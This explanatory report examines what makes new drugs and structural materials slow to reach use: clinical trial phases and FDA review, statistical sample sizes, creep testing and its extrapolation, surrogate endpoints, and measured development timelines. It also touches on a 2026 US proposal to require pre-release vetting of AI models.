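# Regulatory approval and physical testing as causes of long delays in medicines, materials and AI

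## How medicines and materials get from discovery to use

New medicines and structural materials usually come into regular use many years after they first work in a laboratory. Most people put this *lag*, the time from a discovery or first working version to regular use, at ten to fifteen years for a medicine and a decade or two for a material. These figures need checking because people who repeat them seldom say when they start and stop counting. The lag for the same drug is much longer if counted from the first work on the disease mechanism than from the first dose in a human.

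People commonly attribute most of the delay between discovery and use to proving that a medicine or material works and getting permission to sell it. Artificial intelligence might face a similar delay if it needed similar proof and permission. Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) reported that Kevin Hassett, director of the US National Economic Council, said in May 2026 that the White House was studying an order that would require developers to prove new AI models safe before releasing them, "just like an FDA drug". The FDA, or Food and Drug Administration, decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, objected that AI models are not drugs and that drug approval is a poor template for regulating them. The order that President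 Trump signed in June asked for much less than drug approval does. According to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026), developers may choose whether to give the government access to *frontier models*, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability then available, 30 days before release.

Whether the history of drugs and materials is relevant to AI depends on what took the time, which cannot be determined from the total number of years alone. Ten years might be spent on one long trial, or on four failed compounds and a short trial of the fifth, and the lesson for software would be different in each case.

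### The path of a drug

Work on a drug generally begins with a *target*, a molecule in the body (often a protein) that plays a part in the disease. Researchers screen large numbers of compounds for ones that affect the target, then test the better ones in cells and animals. They measure how potent each compound is, whether the body absorbs it, where it travels, how quickly the body breaks it down and how it leaves. A compound can act strongly on its target and still be useless because of one of these other properties. The compound that does best in these tests becomes the *candidate*. Bose estimates that this stage takes about six years in *Understanding the Drug Development Process*, an explainer sponsored by a laboratory supplier.

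The formal animal tests come next, and their purpose is fairly narrow. Toxicologists typically use at least two animal models to find out what doses do harm, so that the first human volunteers can begin at a dose that is probably safe. Such tests cannot show that the drug will work in people, since an animal version of a disease may differ from the human one. Bose gives this stage two to three years, which makes eight or nine years before any human being takes the drug. Sertkaya and Berger (2024), in *Drug Development*, a study for the US health department, put everything before human trials at 31 months on average. Much of the gap probably comes from the clock, which Sertkaya and Berger start when chemists synthesise the compound. (They also list target discovery among the work that their figure covers, which is odd, as it would normally come earlier.)

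In the United States the company must then file an investigational new drug application, which contains the animal data, how the company makes the drug, and the trial plans. FDA reviewers have 30 days to look for unreasonable risks to the volunteers, and they can stop a trial with a "clinical hold". *Step 3* of the FDA's public guide to clinical research describes such holds as rare.

Human trials come in three phases, each of which answers a different question.

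- *Phase I* asks how much of the drug people can tolerate. It takes 20 to 100 participants, often healthy volunteers, and a single study lasts several months. Researchers raise the dose and watch for acute side effects. For cancer drugs they enrol patients with the cancer.
- *Phase II* looks for early signs of benefit in up to several hundred patients, over a few months to two years. These studies are too small to settle whether the drug works. Their main product is a better design for the next trial, together with more data on side effects.
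- *Phase III* is the large confirmation, in 300 to 3,000 patients over one to four years. Researchers compare the drug with a placebo or with the existing treatment, and the greater size and length bring out side effects that smaller studies miss.

eCFR's *§ 312.21 Phases of an investigation* allows the phases to overlap in the US. Sertkaya and Berger estimate that a sponsor starts Phase II about 17 months into a Phase I that lasts about 28 months, so adding up the lengths of the phases overstates the lag. Adding up the FDA's durations can also understate it, because each is for one study and a phase may include several. Sertkaya and Berger count an average of 2.66 Phase III trials for each new drug.

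A *pivotal trial* is one whose result is meant to be the basis for the approval decision. Most pivotal trials are Phase III trials, but trials in other phases can also be pivotal. The FDA historically relied on two pivotal trials, and Prasad and Makary (2026), who both held senior posts at the agency at the time, give the statistical reason in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*. If a drug has no effect, one trial at the usual threshold will still favour it by chance 250 times in 10,000, while two independent trials will both favour it only about 6 times in 10,000 (0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625). The second trial adds expense and, if it starts only after the first ends, years of delay.

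Prasad and Makary announced that one trial with supporting evidence would become the default for FDA approval. US law has permitted this since 1997, and *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that from 2017 the most common number of studies behind an approval was one. The announcement's status is uncertain, partly because both men have left the agency. According to Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised “substantial Evidence” Draft Guidance*, the FDA's June 2026 draft guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products*, promotes the single trial as a routine path but does not make it the default. The FDA's public guide still calls for two trials.

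After the trials, the company files a new drug application with reports of every study and a proposed label. The FDA has 60 days to decide whether to accept it for review. According to FDA's *Step 4*, reviewers have six to ten months to reach a decision on a complete application. Physicians and statisticians go through the clinical data again, a pharmacologist goes through the animal data, and inspectors visit trial sites to look for fabricated or withheld results. *Review time* is the time a regulator takes to decide on a complete application, excluding the years spent on the tests the regulator required. Sertkaya and Berger's average of 16.2 months for the review stage also includes the time companies spent answering the agency's questions. Reviewers can also ask for another study, and the decision then has to wait for a new trial.

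The company develops its manufacturing process alongside this work. A chemist on the FDA's team examines how the company makes the drug, how stable it is and what impurities it contains, so the company needs a process that gives the same product in every batch and a plant to run it in, not just a laboratory method that yields a few pure grams. Testing continues after approval in Phase IV, when researchers follow several thousand patients for harms that the earlier trials were too small or too short to reveal.

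### The path of a structural material

Structural materials, such as the aluminium alloy in a wing or the steel in a bridge, have to carry a load. No single agency oversees their whole path from discovery to use the way the FDA oversees a drug's. The US government has run a programme since 2011 to shorten that path. The National Science and Technology Council's *Materials Genome Initiative Strategic Plan* (2021) describes the programme's aim as predicting how a material behaves from its composition, processing and service history. Processing and service history account for much of the path, because an alloy's strength depends on how the maker cast, rolled and heated the metal, and on what has happened to the part since, as well as on its chemical formula.

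The path starts with a laboratory sample, perhaps a few grams, on which researchers measure some attractive property. They naturally report results from good specimens, but a manufacturer needs a repeatable process, and scaling up can change the material. A large ingot, for instance, cools more slowly than a small one, so its grains grow to a different size. Engineers adjust temperatures, times and raw materials until the large version behaves like the small one, then write the process down as a specification and stop changing it.

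*Qualification* is proof that a material made by such a fixed process reliably has the stated properties. The maker, often with a customer, produces several separate batches and tests specimens from each. Because these tests assess the process as much as the material, the results may no longer apply if the maker later moves to a new furnace or buys resin from another supplier. The maker then has to repeat at least some of the tests.

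Designers then need a *design allowable*, a strength value that a stated share of the material's output exceeds with stated confidence. They cannot rely on the average strength, because about half of the material will be weaker. US rules for airliners require 95 per cent confidence that 99 per cent of the output will exceed the value where the loss of one member would destroy a component's structural integrity, or that 90 per cent will exceed it where other members would take up the load. Suppose that ten specimens break at 500 megapascals on average, with a standard deviation of 20, and that strengths follow the normal curve. The allowable for 90 per cent of the output is then about 453 megapascals. With thirty specimens and the same average and spread, it rises to about 464. More tests therefore let designers use more of a material's strength, while parts made from a material with few test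 results have to be heavier than necessary. Designers want similar data for heat, cold, moisture, repeated loading and creep, the slow stretching of a material under steady load.

*Certification* is an authority's finding that a finished product, such as an aircraft, meets its safety rules. It is often confused with qualification, which covers a material and the process that makes it, and which companies can complete among themselves without the authority. A qualified alloy may therefore sit unused for years because nobody is designing a new aircraft. A second aircraft can reuse the alloy's test data but needs its own certificate. Carbon fibre in an aircraft wing has to go through certification, while the same fibre in a tennis racket does not. The delay from certification therefore depends on the use rather than the material. For drugs, the FDA judges the compound, the way of making it and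 the intended use in one decision.

Supply is the last step, and it can delay a material even after it has passed every test. Manufacturers are reluctant to design a product around a material that only one plant makes, and without their orders the plant's owner is reluctant to expand.

### Five causes of delay

Some tests must run for a fixed time. To learn whether a drug keeps patients alive for three years, doctors have to wait three years, and more money or staff won't shorten the wait. The same is true of a creep test run at the temperature and load of real service. Testers can sometimes measure an earlier sign instead of the final outcome. Prasad and Makary recall that the FDA approved the leukaemia drug imatinib in 2001 based on changes in blood counts. This saves time, but testers have to assume that the early sign correlates with the outcome people care about.

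Other tests are slow because they need many cases, which take time to find. Sertkaya and Berger report an average of 51 patients per trial in Phase I, 235 in Phase II and 630 in Phase III. A sponsor can spend more to open a trial at more hospitals and fill it faster, as long as there are patients left to enrol. An alloy maker who needs specimens from several production batches is in a similar position. Both causes can delay the same trial, for example if the team takes two years to enrol its patients and must then follow the last of them for three more.

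People who complain of slow regulators usually mean the wait for a decision: the 30 days before human trials, the 60 days before review, and the six to ten months of the review itself. These waits are short compared with the trials. A company runs a three-year trial partly because the FDA will not approve the drug without it, and partly because doctors, insurers and the company itself want to know whether the drug works. Writers therefore differ on whether to attribute those three years to regulation or to testing. The answer depends on how much of the trial the company would have run if no rule had required it, which a timeline doesn't show.

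Failure can add further delay by forcing developers to start again. *Attrition* is the loss of candidates that fail or are dropped by their makers during development, and the *likelihood of approval* is the share of candidates entering Phase I that regulators eventually approve. Multiplying Sertkaya and Berger's rates for the separate stages gives a likelihood of about one in eight. A team whose compound fails in Phase III may have to return to the search for a candidate after losing several years, and a maker whose batches vary too much has to change the process and begin qualification again. An approved drug's history, measured from that drug's own synthesis, includes little of this. Judging the whole process from such histories is *survivor bias*, the error of judging a process only from the cases that succeeded.

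The remaining cause of delay is developing the manufacturing process and building the plant. This is the easiest cause to overlook because the work can go on during the trials, which attract the attention. Sertkaya and Berger leave it out of their cost estimates and warn that the missing costs could be significant.

The delays from these causes do not simply add up, because some of them overlap. For example, a drug might need a three-year trial, then a one-year review, and a manufacturing plant that takes four years to build. If work on the plant starts on the first day of the trial, a better method that cut the trial to one year would not get the drug to patients any sooner, because the plant would still take four years.

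## The statistics and physics that set how long a test takes

Even without a regulator, a company would have to find out whether its drug worked. Some patients recover without treatment and others die despite good treatment, so a doctor who gives a drug to ten people learns little from the results. The trial has to be large enough to distinguish the drug's effect from this variation, and statisticians can calculate the necessary size before the trial starts.

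### How many patients a trial needs

Suppose researchers give a drug to n patients and a placebo to n others, then compare the average blood pressure of the two groups. Let σ be the standard deviation of blood pressure among patients, and δ the true difference that the drug makes. Even if the drug does nothing, the two averages will differ by chance, typically by about σ√(2/n), which is the standard error of the difference. Researchers normally claim an effect only if the difference is at least 1.96 standard errors, because a useless drug would produce a difference that large, in either direction, only 5 per cent of the time.

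They also want a good chance of passing this threshold if the drug does work. That chance is the trial's *power*. For a power of 90 per cent, the true difference has to lie a further 1.282 standard errors beyond the threshold, or 3.242 in total. Setting δ equal to 3.242 standard errors and solving for n gives the number of patients in each group:

n = 2(z_α/2 + z_β)²σ²/δ²

Here z_α/2 is 1.960 and z_β is 1.282. For an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, σ²/δ² is 25 and n is about 525 in each group, so the trial needs about 1,050 patients. A lower power of 80 per cent requires about 393 in each group, according to *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*.

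The size of a drug's effect changes the number of patients a trial needs far more than the choice of power does. *Statistical primer* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2018) points out that halving the effect quadruples the number of patients. Detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations would take about 2,100 patients in each group, while detecting an effect of one standard deviation would take 21. A dramatic cure is therefore quick to prove. Trials are large partly because most new drugs are only modestly better than a placebo or the existing treatment.

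How long a trial takes depends on the number of patients, how fast they enrol and how long researchers follow them. If the hospitals in the trial enrol 35 patients a month, they need 30 months to enrol 1,050. If the researchers measure the outcome a year after each patient starts, the trial takes 42 months. Doubling the number of hospitals would cut this to 27 months, and ten times as many would cut it to 15, but no amount of money would cut it below the 12 months of follow-up. To detect the smaller effect of 0.1 standard deviations, the original hospitals would need ten years for enrolment alone.

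### Trials that wait for events

Many trials count events, such as deaths or heart attacks, instead of averaging a measurement. Their statistical power depends on the number of events, and only indirectly on the number of patients. *BioPETsurv*, a paper on software for planning such trials, gives the number of events needed as 4(z_α/2 + z_β)²/(ln HR)². HR is the *hazard ratio*, the rate of events among patients on the drug divided by the rate among the others. A drug that cuts the rate by a quarter has a hazard ratio of 0.75, and at 80 per cent power the formula gives 380 events. The trial of colchicine, an anti-inflammatory drug, described in *Design of a randomised, placebo-controlled, double-blind multicentre study* requires at least 380 events, which in this case are knee and hip replacements.

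The organisers of such a trial can continue until they have enough events. According to *Innovating Clinical Trials for Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis*, the trial then reaches its planned power even if they guessed the event rate wrongly, but they cannot know the end date in advance. For example, the protocol *Aspirin and Simvastatin Combination for Cardiovascular Events Prevention Trial in Diabetes (ACCEPT-D)* required 515 patients to have a heart attack, stroke or similar event. The organisers expected 2.5 per cent of patients to have one each year. They planned to enrol 5,170 patients over 18 months and expected to finish five years after the first patient joined. If enrolment or events were slower than expected, they would extend the follow-up.

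If the aspirin trial had enrolled twice as many patients over the same 18 months, it would have reached 515 events in about three years. A higher event rate would also have shortened the trial, which is one reason Covid-19 vaccine trials could finish within months while the virus was spreading.

Faster enrolment shortens a trial by less than the enrolment time it saves. *The Impact of Design Misspecifications on Survival Outcomes in Cancer Clinical Trials* simulated cancer trials that stopped at 162 events, and found a median length of 4.44 years when enrolment took two years and 5.54 years when it took four. Cutting two years from enrolment shortened the trial by only about 1.1 years because, when enrolment is slow, patients who joined early are already having events while hospitals look for the rest.

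Organisers can instead run a longer trial with fewer patients. *Multi-center, randomized, placebo-controlled trial of nocturnal oxygen therapy* describes a trial in chronic lung disease that began in November 2009 with a target of 600 patients. Recruitment went badly, and in 2012 the steering committee recommended following patients for four years instead of three so that more of them would reach an event. The organisers calculated that 320 patients would then be enough.

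Enrolling more patients can shorten a trial only up to a point. The organisers of the oxygen trial originally chose three years because an earlier British trial of continuous oxygen had shown no visible effect for the first 500 days. Even with ten thousand patients, a trial that stopped after one year would probably have missed the benefit. Extra patients also cannot shorten the wait when a trial measures an outcome at a set time. Hickey and colleagues describe a trial of heart bypass surgery, begun in 2004, that compared ten-year survival after grafts from one chest artery or two. The investigators expected deaths to fall from 25 to 20 per cent and calculated that they needed 2,928 patients. Even if surgeons had operated on all of them in a single month, measuring ten-year survival would still have taken ten years.

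### Harms that nobody has seen yet

Researchers also want to know what a drug does not do. If a side effect strikes each patient with probability p, the chance that n patients all escape it is (1 − p)^n. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* sets this chance equal to 5 per cent to find the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95 per cent confidence. Taking logarithms, and using the fact that ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, gives the number of patients needed at any confidence C:

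n = −ln(1 − C)/p

If a side effect never appears among the n patients in a drug's trials, the upper limit on its rate is about 3/n at 95 per cent confidence, because −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes this shortcut, known as the rule of three, as a standard way to set such a limit. To rule out a side effect that affects 1 patient in 1,000, researchers must therefore give the drug to about 3,000 patients and see no case.

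These numbers are large compared with ordinary trials. The average Phase III trial in Sertkaya and Berger has 630 patients. Even if all of them took the drug and none had the side effect, the result would exclude only rates above about 1 in 210, and in a real trial perhaps half would be taking something else. Ruling out a harm of 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 patients, more than almost any company enrols before approval. The same formula applies to any independent trials without a failure, including miles driven by a self-driving car.

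The calculation assumes that the harm never occurs without the drug, which is often false. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of whether an inhaled painkiller harms the liver. If none of 1,250 patients had developed liver problems, the researchers could have ruled out a rate above 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected about 16 of the patients to have liver problems even without the drug, so they added a comparison group of similar size and used data from 10,000 more patients from another period. Distinguishing a small added risk from a background rate generally takes more patients than ruling out a harm that never occurs without the drug.

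### Ageing a material faster with heat

Engineers have a similar problem with creep, a slow stretching that heat speeds up. A steel pipe in a power station may have to carry hot steam for 100,000 hours, or about eleven years. To avoid waiting that long to choose a steel, laboratories test specimens at a higher temperature, where they break sooner, and calculate how long the steel would last in service.

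The most common way to do this dates from the 1950s, when F. R. Larson and J. Miller assumed that heat speeds up creep in the way it speeds up many chemical reactions. The time to rupture, t, is then proportional to e^(Q/RT), where T is the temperature in kelvins, R is the gas constant, and Q is the energy barrier that atoms must overcome to move. After taking logarithms and rearranging, one finds that for a given stress the quantity

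T(C + log t)

has the same value at every temperature. C is a constant, typically about 20 for metals when t is in hours and the logarithm is to base 10. For 100,000 hours at 650 °C, which is 923.15 kelvins, the quantity is 923.15 × (20 + 5), or about 23,079. At 700 °C, or 973.15 kelvins, log t has to be 3.716 to give the same value, so t is about 5,200 hours. A test of seven months therefore stands in for one of eleven years.

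The calculation works only if the hot specimen fails by the same process as the pipe, but faster. If the fine particles that strengthen the steel dissolve at 700 °C but not at 650 °C, the hot test will make a good steel look weak. If engineers speed up a test by raising the load as well as the temperature, the specimen may break before some slow change in the metal can weaken it, and the steel will look stronger than it is.

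Something like this happened with Grade 91, a chromium steel used in power stations. In *Creep data sheet for 9Cr-1Mo-V-Nb steel tubes, plates and pipe*, Kimura, Taniuchi and colleagues (2025) tested eleven commercial batches at 450 to 725 °C. At 600 °C and above, the steel's strength dropped markedly as the time to rupture approached 100,000 hours. They connect such losses to slow changes inside the metal, which affect the steel differently at high and low stress. They fitted the Larson–Miller relation separately to the two stress ranges, and the constant C was 31 to 32 for high stress and about 20 for low stress.

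With C at 31, a test of 1,400 hours at 700 °C appears to be equivalent to 100,000 hours at 650 °C, compared with only about 25,000 hours with C at 20. When Kimura and colleagues fitted all the data together, they also estimated that the steel can bear 83 to 87 megapascals for 100,000 hours at 600 °C, depending on the method, up from 78 when they split the data.

Engineers have made this mistake in working plants. *Development of 500,000-hour material strength standards of 9Cr-1Mo-V steel* (Kimura, 2024) describes a steam pipe leak at a power station in June 2004. Investigators concluded that the steel, from the same broad family as Grade 91, had lower creep strength than the estimate used to set its design stress. Japan then lowered the allowable stress for the steel.

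Design codes deal with this uncertainty partly through safety margins. For parts outside nuclear plants, the boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) limits the design stress, below 815 °C, to 67 per cent of the average stress that would break the steel after 100,000 hours. The design stress must also not exceed 80 per cent of the minimum stress that would break the steel after that time, or the average stress that produces creep of 0.01 per cent per 1,000 hours. For reactors with a 60-year design life, the required period rises to 500,000 hours.

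Codes also limit how many hours of service a designer may assume. *Technical Background For The Update And Extension Of The Time-Dependent Allowable Stresses* (Sham and McMurtrey, 2022) reports that ASME's reactor rules covered two common stainless steels for up to 300,000 hours, and that work was under way to reach 500,000. According to the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, the existing allowable stresses date from the 1970s, when committees had far fewer creep tests to draw on. ASME extended its values for Grade 91 steel to 500,000 hours in 2019, and the NRC endorsed them in 2023.

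Engineering practice, as well as rules, determines how long the underlying tests must run. Kimura puts the limit of reliable extrapolation at about three times the length of the tests, so a 100,000-hour value requires tests of nearly four years, and a 500,000-hour value requires some that last almost twenty. A laboratory can buy more furnaces and test every batch at once, but this does not shorten the longest test. Testing many batches is still useful because different batches of Grade 91 differed about tenfold in their time to rupture.

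Simulation has not removed the need for these tests. *A dual-scale stochastic analysis framework for creep failure considering microstructural randomness* (2025) modelled creep in Inconel 617, a nickel alloy, at 950 °C. The researchers tuned the model to experiments at two stresses and used it to predict rupture times at others, but left out creep beyond 10,000 hours because they lacked experimental data and the simulations required a lot of computation. *Mechanistic transition between inter- and trans-granular creep cracking* (2026) went further with the same alloy and reproduced, "to some extent", the change in its rupture behaviour at low stress. The evidence for this model came from comparing its predictions with experiments other laboratories had already run. A model that has passed such comparisons could reduce the number of long tests for similar alloys, but using it for a new alloy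 or a much longer life assumes that no unfamiliar process takes over.

### Surrogate endpoints

Doctors can shorten a trial by measuring a *surrogate endpoint*, an early sign such as tumour size, cholesterol level or the blood counts behind imatinib's approval, in place of the final outcome. The trial may also need fewer patients, because every patient has a blood pressure to measure but only a few would have a stroke in any given year. Hickey and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical trial of watermelon extract that looks for a fall of 7 mmHg in blood pressure after six weeks. With a standard deviation of 10 mmHg and 80 per cent power, the formula above gives only 33 patients in each group.

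Fleming and DeMets wrote in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (1996) that a treatment's effect on a surrogate must reliably predict its effect on the real outcome. This is a stronger condition than correlation. People with high cholesterol have more heart attacks, but that alone does not show that a drug that lowers cholesterol will prevent them.

The drug simvastatin lowers cholesterol within weeks, but until the 1990s nobody had proved that lowering cholesterol prolonged life. The Scandinavian Simvastatin Survival Study gave simvastatin or a placebo to 4,444 people with heart disease and raised cholesterol. After about five years, 8 per cent of those on simvastatin had died, compared with 12 per cent of those on the placebo.

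Doctors who treated irregular heartbeats relied on a misleading surrogate. Heart attack survivors with many extra beats were more likely to die, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the beats. In the late 1980s, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared such drugs with a placebo. According to Healthy Skepticism, a group that campaigns against misleading drug promotion, two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, reduced the irregular beats, but patients who took them were more than twice as likely to die as those who took the placebo. NIH, the US medical research agency, still uses the case as a warning about surrogates, but acknowledges that trials based on them are easier, faster and cheaper.

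Fleming and DeMets's diagrams, reprinted in University of Washington lecture slides, show several ways a surrogate can fail. It may be a by-product of the disease rather than a step towards the outcome. The disease may do its damage by several routes, while the drug blocks only the one that passes through the surrogate. Or the drug may have a separate effect, which is probably what happened with the heart drugs, since they could provoke rhythms more dangerous than the ones they suppressed. This last problem closely resembles the one with Grade 91, where the result depended on a process that the short test missed.

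In both fields, somebody has to run the long test at least once to learn whether the short one can be trusted. If it can, later drugs or alloys that work in much the same way can use the short test. This saves the least time for a new kind of drug or material, because nobody has yet compared the early sign with the final outcome.

### Three kinds of waiting

Measuring ten-year survival, harms that take years to develop, or creep over the longest periods requires waiting for that time to pass. Only a surrogate, an accelerated test or a simulation can shorten the wait, and each risks giving a wrong answer.

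Other tests wait for cases to accumulate. Organisers can shorten this wait by paying to include more hospitals or by selecting patients at high risk, who have events sooner. *BioPETsurv* is designed for trials that use a biological marker to select these patients. Such trials need fewer patients, but organisers must screen more people to find them. In rare diseases, there may not be enough patients anywhere. Hickey and colleagues suggest pooling patients across hospitals or choosing an outcome that combines several kinds of event, but the trial can still be too small.

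A test may also have to wait for an earlier result. Researchers must estimate a drug's effect before they can set the size of its trial. *A review and re-interpretation of a group-sequential approach to sample size re-estimation* gives the example of a trial planned to detect an effect of 0.35 standard deviations, which needs 129 patients in each group for 80 per cent power. If the true effect is 0.25, it needs about 250 in each group. One remedy is to run the trial in two stages and use the results of the first to set the size of the second.

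Companies can avoid some of this waiting by enrolling more patients. Suppose a company has four possible doses of a drug. It could compare them in a small trial, then give the best one to 525 patients and a placebo to another 525. Or it could test all four in the large trial, which would save the months spent on the small one but take 2,625 patients instead of 1,050, before adding any more to correct for the extra comparisons. Three-quarters of the patients on the drug would receive a dose that the company later abandoned. Whatever its budget, the company could not responsibly give the highest dose to 525 people until a few volunteers had taken it safely.

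## What records of approved drugs show about development time

A successful drug typically takes eight to ten years to get from its first human trial to approval. Published figures for drug development range from about seven years to more than forty, mainly because researchers use different start and end points. They also study different drugs, and some report means while others report medians.

### From the first human trial

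The most direct way to measure development time is to follow each drug from the start of its first Phase I trial to its first approval in any country. Smith, Hart and colleagues did this in *Accelerating Drug Development* (2026) for drugs first approved between 2020 and 2024, excluding Covid-19 products. The median was about eight years overall, 7.6 for infectious diseases, 8.1 for cancer and 9.2 for immunology.

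Drugs within one field differed far more than this. A quarter of the cancer drugs took less than 5.7 years, and another quarter took more than 11.8. The lung cancer drug sotorasib took 2.8 years. Its maker, Amgen, ran Phase I straight into Phase II, and the FDA accepted tumour shrinkage as a surrogate endpoint. Very short times can also be errors. Another cancer drug, Loqtorzi, looked exceptionally fast until the researchers found that it had already gone through Phase I work in another country.

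Smith and colleagues work for IQVIA, a company that runs clinical trials for drug makers. IQVIA's research institute publishes its own annual figure, which is longer. The institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) gives a median of ten years for 2025. Both figures appear to cover the time from the start of Phase I to approval, since Roland (2025), in *Global Trends in R&D 2025*, describes the institute's previous figure that way. But the institute counts each combination of a drug and a disease as a separate programme. A drug approved for lung cancer and, four years later, for breast cancer would appear once in Smith and colleagues' data, at the earlier date, and twice in the institute's. Smith and colleagues also stress that they report actual times, not composite averages, which suggests that the institute adds together typical lengths of trials and gaps. Smith and colleagues' eight-year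 figure is therefore probably closer to the time individual drugs took.

The institute also revises its figure after publication. Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026) lists 9.7 years for 2023, 8.9 for 2024 and 10 for 2025. Roland had originally reported 9.3 for 2024, so the revision lowered that year's figure by 0.4 years. The apparent jump in 2025 could also shrink.

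The US health department's figures, reported by Sertkaya and Berger, are means for separate phases: 27.8 months for Phase I, 34.0 for Phase II, 38.0 for Phase III and 16.2 for review. These add up to 116 months, or 9.7 years, but the phases overlap. Older data on the overlaps suggest that Phase II starts about 17 months after Phase I does, Phase III starts about 27 months after that, and the application follows about 26 months later. With the review, the total is then about 86 months, or 7.2 years, which is two and a half years less than the simple sum.

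*Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* cites a median of about 8.3 years for the clinical development of innovative drugs, with means often around 9.1 years. Mean development times are usually higher than medians because a few drugs take extremely long.

### From the first trial to reimbursement

Most patients cannot get an approved drug if nobody will pay for it. AJMC's *Drug Development-to-Reimbursement Timelines Show Little Progress Over a Decade* (2026) describes a study by Hediger and colleagues that measures the time until an insurer or health system covers the drug. The study examined drugs approved from 2014 to 2024, including 519 in the United States, 412 each in France and Germany, and 395 in Switzerland. The median time from the start of human testing to reimbursement was 9.3 years in the US, 8.9 in Germany, 9.8 in Switzerland and 11.1 in France. The US figure uses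 the date when a Medicare drug plan covered the drug, which may differ from the date for private insurance.

The US figure is longer than Smith and colleagues' eight years partly because it includes the wait for coverage. It also ends at events in the US, while theirs ends at the first approval in any country. The US median rose from 9.0 years for the earliest approvals to 9.35 for the latest, but the confidence intervals overlap, so the rise could be due to chance.

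Comparisons between countries are harder to interpret because each country approved a different set of drugs. The study also counts all the time between the first human test and the application as clinical development. If a company finishes its trials and then waits a year to apply in Europe, that year makes European clinical development look slower. Brown University School of Public Health's *Timing is everything* (2026) reports that differences in drug availability between countries depend more on when companies apply than on how fast regulators review.

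Reimbursement can be quick. AJMC (2024) reports that the wait after approval was about half a year in Germany and Switzerland. *Reimbursement decision-making system in Poland systematically compared to other countries* lists 133 days for Germany, 340 for England, 497 for France and 844 for Poland, but these figures come from separate analyses that may measure the wait differently.

### Starting the clock before the first trial

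The common claim that a medicine takes ten to fifteen years to develop is consistent with measurements that start from a patent. The IQVIA Institute (2024) measured the time from the first relevant patent or the first human trial, whichever came earlier, to the drug's US launch. The median was 13.3 years for the 57 new drugs launched in 2023, up from 11.4 the year before. Aitken (2024) reports in *Evolution of drug development* that the median varied between 11 and 16 years over the decade. Such large year-to-year changes probably reflect which drugs happened to launch as well as any change in how companies work.

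A team at Bentley University started much earlier, with the science behind each drug. McNamee, Walsh and Ledley (2017), in *Timelines of translational science*, examined 138 drugs that the FDA approved from 2010 to 2014. For each drug they counted publications about its target, or about the natural protein that the drug copies. In 102 cases the total followed an S-shaped curve:

log N = log L / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

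N is the total number of publications by year t, L is the limit it approaches, r is the growth rate and t₀ is the midpoint. The researchers defined a field's *initiation* as the point where growth accelerates most, and its *established* point as the one where growth slows most. These points lie 1.317/r years before and after the midpoint. The median field took 25 years to go from initiation to its established point.

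The median time from initiation to FDA approval was 36 years. Human trials and review took a median of 8 of those years (mean 9.4, range 4 to 20). *Modeling timelines for translational science in cancer*, a related study from the same university, found that cancer drugs approved between 1990 and 2006 took an average of 41 years from initiation to approval. Trials and review of those drugs took about 7 years on average.

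These measures give development times of decades because they include years before anyone could have designed the drug. Ivacaftor, for example, treats cystic fibrosis by acting on a protein that researchers identified in the mid-1980s. McNamee and colleagues' curve puts the initiation at 1976, when geneticists were still looking for the rough location of the gene. Researchers spent much of the following decade finding out what was wrong in the disease, and it would be odd to call this a delay in developing ivacaftor.

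Counting from a specific discovery gives a shorter time. McNamee and colleagues cite one study that found an average of 25 years from the key enabling discovery to market, and another that found a median of 22 years from the publication identifying the target or first compound to approval. For drugs in both their data and the second study, their initiation date was about 12 years earlier on average than the second study's starting date. Subtracting 12 from 36 gives 24, so most of the difference comes from when the count starts.

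None of the drugs won approval before its field reached the established point. Drugs that entered trials before that point spent an average of 11.5 years in development, compared with 8.5 for those that entered later. Better knowledge of a target may well make trials faster. But McNamee and colleagues note that many other factors can also affect development times, such as the type of disease and the FDA's faster review tracks, and that separating their effects would take further research.

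### How the years divide

The table combines several sources, so it describes a plausible path rather than the history of an actual drug. Each phase is measured from its start to the start of the next, so overlaps are not counted twice.

| Stage | Months | Clock | Kind of figure and source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | About 72 | Start of the search to a candidate | Rough estimate, Bose |
| Animal tests | 24 to 36 | Candidate to first human trial | Rough estimate, Bose |
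| Phase I | 17 | Start of Phase I to start of Phase II | Mean, calculated from Sertkaya and Berger |
| Phase II | 27 | Start of Phase II to start of Phase III | Mean, calculated from Sertkaya and Berger |
| Phase III | 26 | Start of Phase III to application | Mean, calculated from Sertkaya and Berger |
| Idle time between trials | 17, already included in the phases | End of one trial to start of the next, across a programme | Typical value for 2024, Roland |
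| Review | 16 | Application to approval | Mean, Sertkaya and Berger |
| Reimbursement | About 6 | Approval to coverage in Germany or Switzerland | Approximate, AJMC |

The total is about 16 years. Measured from when chemists synthesise the compound, it is about ten years, because Sertkaya and Berger's 31 months replace the first two rows.

Review accounts for about 8 per cent of the longer path and 13 per cent of the shorter one. Its share rises to 19 per cent of the time from the first human trial to approval, but Sertkaya and Berger count the time companies spend answering the FDA's questions as part of review. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives 1.3 years of review out of 10.5 for 2011 to 2020, or about 12 per cent.

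Review takes up a smaller share of development time for drugs that get faster reviews. *An appraisal of drug development timelines in the Era of precision oncology* reports a median review time of 6.0 months for cancer drugs, compared with 85.2 months between the application to begin human trials and approval. For rare-disease drugs, *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs* found a median FDA review time of 244 days, after about seven years of clinical development. If the FDA had approved these drugs on the day it received the applications, most of the wait would have remained.

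### Idle time between trials

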